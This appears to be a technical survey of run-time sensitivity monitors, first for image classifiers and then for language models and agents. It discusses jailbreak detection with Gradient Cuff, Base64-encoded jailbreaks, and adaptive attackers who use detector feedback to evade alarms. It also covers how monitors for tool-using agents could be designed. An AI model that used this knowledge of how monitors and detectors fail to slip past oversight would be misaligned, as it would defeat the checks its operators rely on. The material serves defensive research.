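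The paper also tests an informed attacker, who tries to make the wrong answer as confident as possible within ε because a large margin is harder to flag. Both detectors still rejected every attack on CIFAR-10, but the certified share fell to between 3% and 24% for the basic detector and between 5% and 30.5% for the refined one.

On ImageNet, the certified share was between 3% and 33% across both detectors. At ε = 0.1, the basic detector missed 12.6% of the attacks that changed the model's answer. Of all attempts, including those that failed to change the answer, at most 2.8% got past the basic detector and 0.9% past the refined one.

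Taking the largest of several local estimates raised the certified share in these tests to between 67.5% and 99.5%. It also roughly doubled the run time and raised the false alarm rate by as much as 7.3 percentage points in the ordinary tests. A larger estimate meets the condition more often, but it still isn't an upper bound.

The results are encouraging, and the CIFAR-10 figures pass Tramèr's plausibility check. At ε = 0.1, the refined detector accepts about 70% of ordinary images, so its robust accuracy can't be higher than that. The robust accuracy that the theorem implies for a classifier at a distance of 0.05 is therefore also at most 70%. In the tests, the VGG16 classifier alone withstood 88.6% of the informed attacks at that distance, so the detector's results don't imply an unusually robust classifier.

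The ImageNet tests are less convincing. With no detector, the model withstood 53% of the informed attacks at ε = 0.5. Tramèr gives 54% as the best result at that distance for classifiers trained to resist attacks. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the 53% appears to cover only images that the model classified correctly. Still, an ordinary network should do much worse than a specially trained one, so the attack was probably far from the strongest possible, and the 0.9% evasion rate is best read as a minimum.

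The test also omits attackers who try to make the detectors' gradient search fail. Both detectors depend on this search around the live input, but the test attacker tries only to raise the wrong answer's margin. The dispute over CLEVER showed that a gradient-based estimate can look reassuring when the gradients are uninformative.

### Watching individual layers

A sensitivity monitor can also compare consecutive layers inside the network. It would then detect a layer that triples a change, even if the next layer cuts the change to a third and leaves the network's overall sensitivity unaffected. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) found in *A Few Large Shifts* that attacks often leave this kind of trace.

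In one study, researchers compared each clean image with an altered version and measured how much their difference grew from one layer to the next. They set a limit for each layer using harmless changes such as cropping, flipping and random noise. This resembles the alarm rule, with a separate limit for each layer. Across 12 combinations of dataset and model, at least one layer exceeded its limit in 87.5% of the attacked pairs and 3.6% of the harmless ones. In the attacked pairs, a single layer accounted for an average of 70% of the total growth.

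A live monitor can't repeat this measurement because it has no clean original to compare with, so Yun and colleagues' detector uses two substitutes. The first uses small auxiliary networks, trained on ordinary images, to reconstruct the features of earlier layers from those of the last one. Large errors concentrated in a few layers suggest an attack. The second, which is the only one that resembles a sensitivity estimate, applies mild learned transformations to the image and compares the change in the prediction with the change in the internal features.

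The combined score had an AUC between 91% and almost 100% against standard attacks, but it did much worse against an attacker who knew the detector. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms and changes limited to 8 steps out of 255, the attack failed on only 20.7–23.4% of the CIFAR-10 images that the model had originally classified correctly, either because the model still classified them correctly or because the detector raised an alarm. Accepting 50% false alarms raised this to 69–75%. The gap between these results, which come from the same paper, illustrates Tramèr's point about fixed attacks.

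The detector is more useful against attackers who don't know about it. In a test where the attacker could see only the classifier's outputs, 97.6% of images remained safe, compared with 5.5% without the detector.

Combining the detector with an adversarially trained classifier kept more than 93% of images safe from the informed attacker at 5% false alarms, though part of that protection comes from the classifier. Tramèr's check does not rule out this figure, because the implied accuracy at 4 steps reaches 79% only if the retrained classifier is right on more than about 90% of ordinary images. But Yun and colleagues note that they tested a limited set of informed attacks, and stronger ones may succeed more often.

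Drift is also a problem for this detector, which raised too many false alarms when the images changed in severe but harmless ways. The researchers then set a new threshold using images from the new conditions, which brought false alarms back to 4.5–5.4% in five such tests. An operator who recalibrates this way needs to be sure that the new images contain no attacks.

### Cascades of robustness checks

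A monitor can also check directly whether the model's answer stays the same everywhere within ε of the live input, without computing a sensitivity value. *A Cascade of Checkers for Run-Time Certification of Local Robustness* (Mangal and Pasareanu, 2022) proposes doing this with a sequence of checks, each needing more computation than the last.

1. An approximate check allows for more behaviour than the network can really show. If no allowed output changes the answer, the input is safe.
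2. If that check is inconclusive, another one covers only part of the network's real behaviour. If it finds a different answer, the input is fragile.
3. An exact check decides the remaining cases.

Of the earlier estimators, a certified upper bound can serve as step 1 and a gradient search as step 2. The exact check prevents alarms caused only by a loose bound. This matters for an autonomous vehicle, where an unnecessary emergency stop can be dangerous. In two case studies, Mangal and Pasareanu found that their cascade rarely needed the exact check, so it can require much less computation on average than in the worst case.

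The cascade doesn't rely on lucky random probes. It also detects an attack within ε that lands in a flat spot, because the ball around the altered input contains the original, for which the model gives a different answer. But it still raises alarms on ordinary inputs that really are fragile. For the standard VGG16 classifier at ε = 0.5, the basic search of Zhang and colleagues found a different answer near 92.7% of ordinary images. Those differences are real, so an exact check would reject at least as many images.

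Exact methods already become slow with a few dozen units per layer, so a live cascade for a large network needs a time limit on step 3 and a rule for inputs that remain undecided. Accepting these inputs gives up the guarantee, while rejecting them brings back the unnecessary alarms that the exact check was meant to prevent.

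## Applying the check to language models

The estimators described so far make a small change to a numerical input and measure how much the numerical output changes. A language model reads and writes text, so an operator first has to decide what counts as a small change to a prompt and how to turn an answer into a number. Most systems also choose each word partly at random, so the answer can change even when the prompt doesn't.

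### Distance between two prompts

There is no word halfway between "approve" and "reject". A tiny edit can also reverse a sentence's meaning, as when adding two characters turns "can" into "can't". A complete rewrite may keep the meaning the same.

One way to measure how far apart two texts are is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) uses it to define a Lipschitz constant for text classifiers. As with images, dividing a text's margin by this constant, and rounding down, gives the number of edits that can't change the answer. For example, if the margin is 5 and the constant is 2, two edits can't change it. On news articles sorted by topic, the method certified a correct answer for 38.8% of texts against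 one edit and 13.9% against two. But it covers only convolutional classifiers and gives one constant for the whole model, so it can't serve as a live check on a large language model.

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each into a vector called an embedding, which has 4,096 numbers in LLaMA-2-7B. An operator can shift these vectors by any amount, which allows smaller steps than replacing words, and can compute gradients as with an image. However, almost none of the shifted vectors match a real token, so no user could type the altered prompt. A steep slope in embedding space is a warning sign, but an operator can't use it to predict how a particular rewording will change the output.

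Shifting all n tokens of a prompt by the same vector v moves the prompt a Euclidean distance of √n · ‖v‖, so a 900-token prompt moves three times as far as a 100-token one. The reference value should therefore come from prompts of similar length.

Paraphrases of a prompt are inputs that users could send, but there is no natural measure of the distance between them. The simplest solution is to count each paraphrase as one step and measure the typical change in the output. The result depends on how the paraphrases were written, so the operator needs to produce them the same way before release and in operation. The paraphrases must also keep the prompt's meaning, because a change in meaning can change the output even if the model is not fragile.

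### Attention and softmax

Most language models combine information from different tokens through self-attention. Each token's new vector is a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens, and a softmax computes the weights from dot products between tokens. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) prove in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

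Dot-product self-attention can be arbitrarily sensitive to its input, as an example with three tokens shows. Let the tokens be the numbers 0, s and −s, and let the attention weights depend on the plain products of these numbers. The token at 0 gives every token equal weight, so its output is their average. By the formula of Kim and colleagues, the slope of that output with respect to the token's own value is the variance of the three values plus 1/3, which is 2s²/3 + 1/3. The slope is 1 for s = 1 and 67 for s = 10, and it keeps growing with s.

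This result rules out a single Lipschitz constant for all conceivable inputs, but a live monitor doesn't need one because it measures the slope at one prompt, where the slope is finite. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that real inputs are also bounded, because a model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length can receive only finitely many prompts. A Lipschitz constant does exist for bounded inputs, though its size depends on their range.

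The result does make a certified reference value less practical. Luo and colleagues report that the known bounds for self-attention grow with sequence length and the size of the inputs, so a bound covering every permitted prompt would probably be far too loose. For a language model, L_ref therefore has to come from measurements on test prompts.

Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that the softmax's limit of 1/2 holds for a family of length measures, including Euclidean length and the largest coordinate. When Nair slightly altered the attention scores inside two language models, the largest ratios of change in weights to change in scores were 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3-8B, so both models came very close to the limit. The limit covers only the step from scores to weights, so it does not show that a language model is stable. The scores are products of token vectors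 and can change much faster than the vectors do. In the three-token example, the slope reaches 67 although the softmax stays within its limit.

The softmax result is more useful for deciding when to remeasure L_ref. Sampling at temperature T divides the logits by T, which changes the limit to 1/(2T). Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the limit from 0.5 to 1, so a reference value based on answers sampled at the old temperature is no longer valid.

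### A procedure for one task

Comparing two answers word by word exaggerates their difference, because one different word early can change all the words that follow. A better method reduces each answer to a single number that matters for the task, such as 1 if the model refused and 0 if it didn't. The check then has four steps.

1. Choose the number to watch, for example the probability of refusal, the score a grader gives the answer, or the log-odds of "yes" against "no".
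2. Alter the live prompt, either by shifting its embeddings slightly or by writing several paraphrases.
3. Estimate the number for the original and each altered prompt, and subtract the variation that comes from sampling alone.
4. Divide the result by L_ref, measured on the same task with the same settings and similar prompt lengths, and raise an alarm if the ratio exceeds κ.

Step 3 requires running each prompt repeatedly. If a share p of N sampled answers is "yes", the variance of that share due to chance is about p(1 − p)/(N − 1). The squared difference between the shares for two wordings includes the chance variance of both, so the operator subtracts both variances.

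The numbers in this example are invented. A travel insurer's assistant tells customers whether their policy covers a claim. The monitor runs a customer's question and five paraphrases 20 times each and records how often the answer is "covered".

| Wording | Share "covered" | Squared difference from original | Chance variance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.90 | – | 0.0047 |
| Paraphrase A | 0.85 | 0.0025 | 0.0067 |
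| Paraphrase B | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Paraphrase C | 0.30 | 0.3600 | 0.0111 |
| Paraphrase D | 0.90 | 0 | 0.0047 |
| Paraphrase E | 0.40 | 0.2500 | 0.0126 |

The average squared difference is 0.123. The chance variance is 0.0047 for the original plus an average of 0.0075 for the paraphrases, or about 0.012. Subtracting this leaves 0.111, and its square root is the sensitivity, 0.33 per rewording. If L_ref is 0.12 and κ is 2, the ratio of sensitivity to L_ref is 2.8, which exceeds κ, so the alarm fires. The assistant's confidence in its answer to the original question seems high, but it usually gives the opposite answer to two of the five paraphrases.

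Skipping the subtraction would distort the results for unclear claims. Suppose the assistant answers "covered" half the time regardless of the wording. Chance alone then produces a typical difference of √(2 × 0.25/20) ≈ 0.16 between two wordings, which is above L_ref. Skipping the subtraction in the test measurements would also raise L_ref and hide real sensitivity. Even after the subtraction, a single result based on 20 samples is rough, so it makes sense to repeat the measurement before acting on an alarm.

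The example takes 120 model runs, which is too many for every customer question. If the answer begins with "yes" or "no", the operator can read the log-odds of these two words from the logits, which removes the sampling noise and reduces the number of runs to six. Computing the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the embeddings takes only about three, but it measures the response to shifted vectors instead of real rewordings.

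### Gradient Cuff

The most similar published method to this procedure is a detector for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give a harmful answer it would normally refuse. In *Gradient Cuff*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2024) found that the probability of refusal tends to change more steeply around jailbreaks than around ordinary prompts. The detector uses this difference in two steps.

1. Sample ten answers to the prompt. If more than half are refusals, reject the prompt.
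2. Otherwise, add the same small random vector to every token's embedding and sample ten more answers. Repeat this with ten different vectors, estimate the gradient of the refusal probability from the changes, and reject the prompt if the length of the gradient exceeds a threshold.

Hu and colleagues set the threshold on ordinary user prompts so that the detector rejects at most a chosen share of them. This matches the alarm rule with L_ref set to a high quantile and κ = 1. They tested the detector with a 5% limit, using six jailbreak methods and 100 harmful requests. The table also includes LLaMA-Guard, a separate model trained to recognise unsafe content.

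| Protected model | Detector | Jailbreaks refused | Ordinary prompts refused |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | First step only | 69.8% | 1.2% |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Both steps | 88.3% | 2.2% |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | LLaMA-Guard | 76.0% | 4.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | First step only | 29.6% | 0.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | Both steps | 74.3% | 3.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | LLaMA-Guard | 77.3% | 4.0% |

The figures for Gradient Cuff include prompts that the protected model refused on its own, so the gain from the second step is the best measure of what the gradient adds. That gain is 18.5 percentage points on LLaMA-2 and 44.7 on Vicuna. LLaMA-Guard did slightly better on Vicuna. But on LLaMA-2, it caught only 4% of the attacks that hid the request by encoding it in Base64, while Gradient Cuff caught 80%. The two detectors could therefore complement each other.

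It is less clear that the second step measures steepness, because it doesn't subtract sampling noise. A random vector with 4,096 standard normal coordinates has a length of about 64, and the detector multiplies each vector by 0.02 before adding it. If the estimate averages over the ten vectors, the gradient length is about 64/(0.02 × √10) ≈ 1,012 times the typical change in the refusal rate. This is consistent with the longest gradients in the paper's table, which are about 1,013. Vicuna's threshold of 131 corresponds to a typical change of 0.13. But chance alone produces a typical change of √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9/10) ≈ 0.13 if a model refuses a prompt one time in ten regardless of how the embeddings shift. On Vicuna, the second step may therefore be detecting occasional refusals, which can still be a good sign of a jailbreak, rather than high local sensitivity.

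Gradient Cuff needs up to 110 model runs per prompt. Hu and colleagues processed them in batches, so running time increased only 11-fold, from about 0.4 to 4.6 seconds. A prompt that the first step rejects takes about one second.

The detector is also less effective against some informed attackers. When one attack method used feedback on which prompts the detector rejected, the share of its jailbreaks that Vicuna refused fell from 69% to 36%. Similar changes to two other methods had little effect.

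Hu and colleagues tried two attack methods on Gemma-7B and Qwen2-7B, the newest models in the paper. The method raised refusals of Base64 attacks from 1% to 66% on Gemma and from 3% to 100% on Qwen2. It raised refusals of attacks copied from Vicuna from 89% to 91% on Gemma and from 76% to 97% on Qwen2. These results suggest that the method is not limited to the LLaMA family, but they don't show how it would perform on the much larger models that companies now deploy.

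### Measured sensitivity in large models

In *Fitting Is Not Enough*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) measured sensitivity without using it as an alarm. They calculated how steeply the prediction error of LLaMA-2-7B changes with each token's embedding. In one input sequence, the gradient was below 0.02 for nearly all tokens but much larger for a few. With values like these, a high quantile is again a safer reference than the maximum.

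Storing the model's weights with only 3 bits each noticeably increased the gradients, although it had little effect on the accuracy of the model's calculations. The earlier estimate that quantisation would barely change sensitivity assumed at least 4 bits. At 3 bits, the typical rounding error is about 14% of a typical weight, and the same calculation gives an increase in sensitivity of about 1% per layer, or 66% over 50 layers. An operator who compresses a model this far should therefore compare sensitivity as well as outputs.

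It is less certain how much this extra sensitivity harms the model. Xu and colleagues modified a compression method so that it also preserved the gradients. On LLaMA-2-7B, this change raised average accuracy across nine tasks from 46.0% to only 46.7%, while the uncompressed model scored 62.0%.

*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) measures sensitivity by recording how 4,096 internal values of a Llama 8B model change when the prompt's format changes, which is close to the paraphrase check. *Breach in the Shield* (2025) measures stability as the largest change in a chosen objective relative to the size of a small perturbation. An alarm based on either measure would also need a reference value from the same task and evidence that high values predict errors.

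### What the defence trilemma rules out

A mathematical result about prompt defences might seem to show that such an alarm can't work. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study defences that rewrite each prompt before the model reads it. A score f measures how unsafe the model's behaviour is, and a prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ. They prove that no such defence can have all three of these properties:

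- It is continuous, meaning that similar prompts lead to similar rewrites.
- It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It makes every prompt safe.

The proof also assumes that f is continuous, that both safe and unsafe prompts exist, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning it doesn't split into separate pieces. Suppose prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1, f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. The defence leaves 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Because the defence is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, where the score is not below the threshold.

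This conclusion is fairly weak, because behaviour exactly at the threshold may be harmless. Bhatt and colleagues therefore add a stronger result for cases where the score rises steeply. Suppose the score rises by 5 per unit of distance from the unchanged prompt, while the defence can lower it by at most 2 per unit. A prompt at distance 0.1 then scores τ + 0.5 before the rewrite and at least τ + 0.3 after it.

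Their experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo is consistent with this result but is weak evidence about real defences. They scored the model's answers to prompts that varied in how indirectly they asked for something harmful and how much authority they claimed. The theorem predicted that 3 of 82 types of prompt would stay unsafe under a smooth defence, and all 3 did. But the researchers had designed this defence to move prompts almost along lines of equal risk. A defence that could jump further, and was therefore not continuous, removed all the unsafe cases.

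The theorem doesn't rule out a sensitivity alarm, because an alarm rejects or redirects a prompt instead of rewriting it with a continuous function. Bhatt and colleagues say the theorem doesn't cover human review, checks on the model's outputs, or classifiers that reject prompts. They also recommend monitoring how close live prompts come to the boundary.

As with a classifier's margin, the safe distance is the gap between score and threshold divided by a valid upper bound on the score's Lipschitz constant. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimated constant was 11.4 with 9 types of prompt and 23.6 with 82. For a prompt that scores 0.2 below the threshold, the larger sample cuts the supposedly safe distance from 0.018 to 0.008, and testing more prompts could reduce it further.

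### Which uses have support

The evidence is strongest for jailbreak detection, though it comes only from small models and uses a score that mixes steepness and sampling noise. Some evidence also supports using the check to compare a heavily compressed model with the original. An alarm for ordinary tasks, such as the insurance example, is still a proposal. To test it, developers could collect answers with known errors and see whether high sensitivity predicts those errors better than the model's own confidence does.

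Agents are harder to check because they carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as web browsers or payment systems, and a change in one step affects the next. If each of ten steps at most doubles a change in its input, the whole chain can multiply it by up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Bhatt and colleagues prove a general version of this limit but have not tested it on a chain of tools. *Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs* (Wu, 2026) proposes estimating a language model's local Lipschitz constants by power iteration on its embeddings, and limiting a product over several turns to keep long conversations safe. Wu presents the wider theory as preliminary.

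An operator could start with the actions that an agent can't undo. Before the agent sends a payment, the monitor could reword the latest tool result five times and compare the log-odds of paying and not paying. With one model run for each of the six wordings, including the original, checking two such actions would take 12 runs. Checking all 50 steps of a task with 120 runs each would take 6,000.

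This would still miss a gradual build-up, because small increases in sensitivity can compound across steps as they do across layers. With κ = 2, ten steps that are each 1.3 times as sensitive as in testing trigger no alarm, but together they can make the whole task 1.3¹⁰ ≈ 14 times as sensitive. To catch this, the monitor would also have to compare complete runs from slightly different starting prompts, in a test environment where the agent's actions have no real effect.
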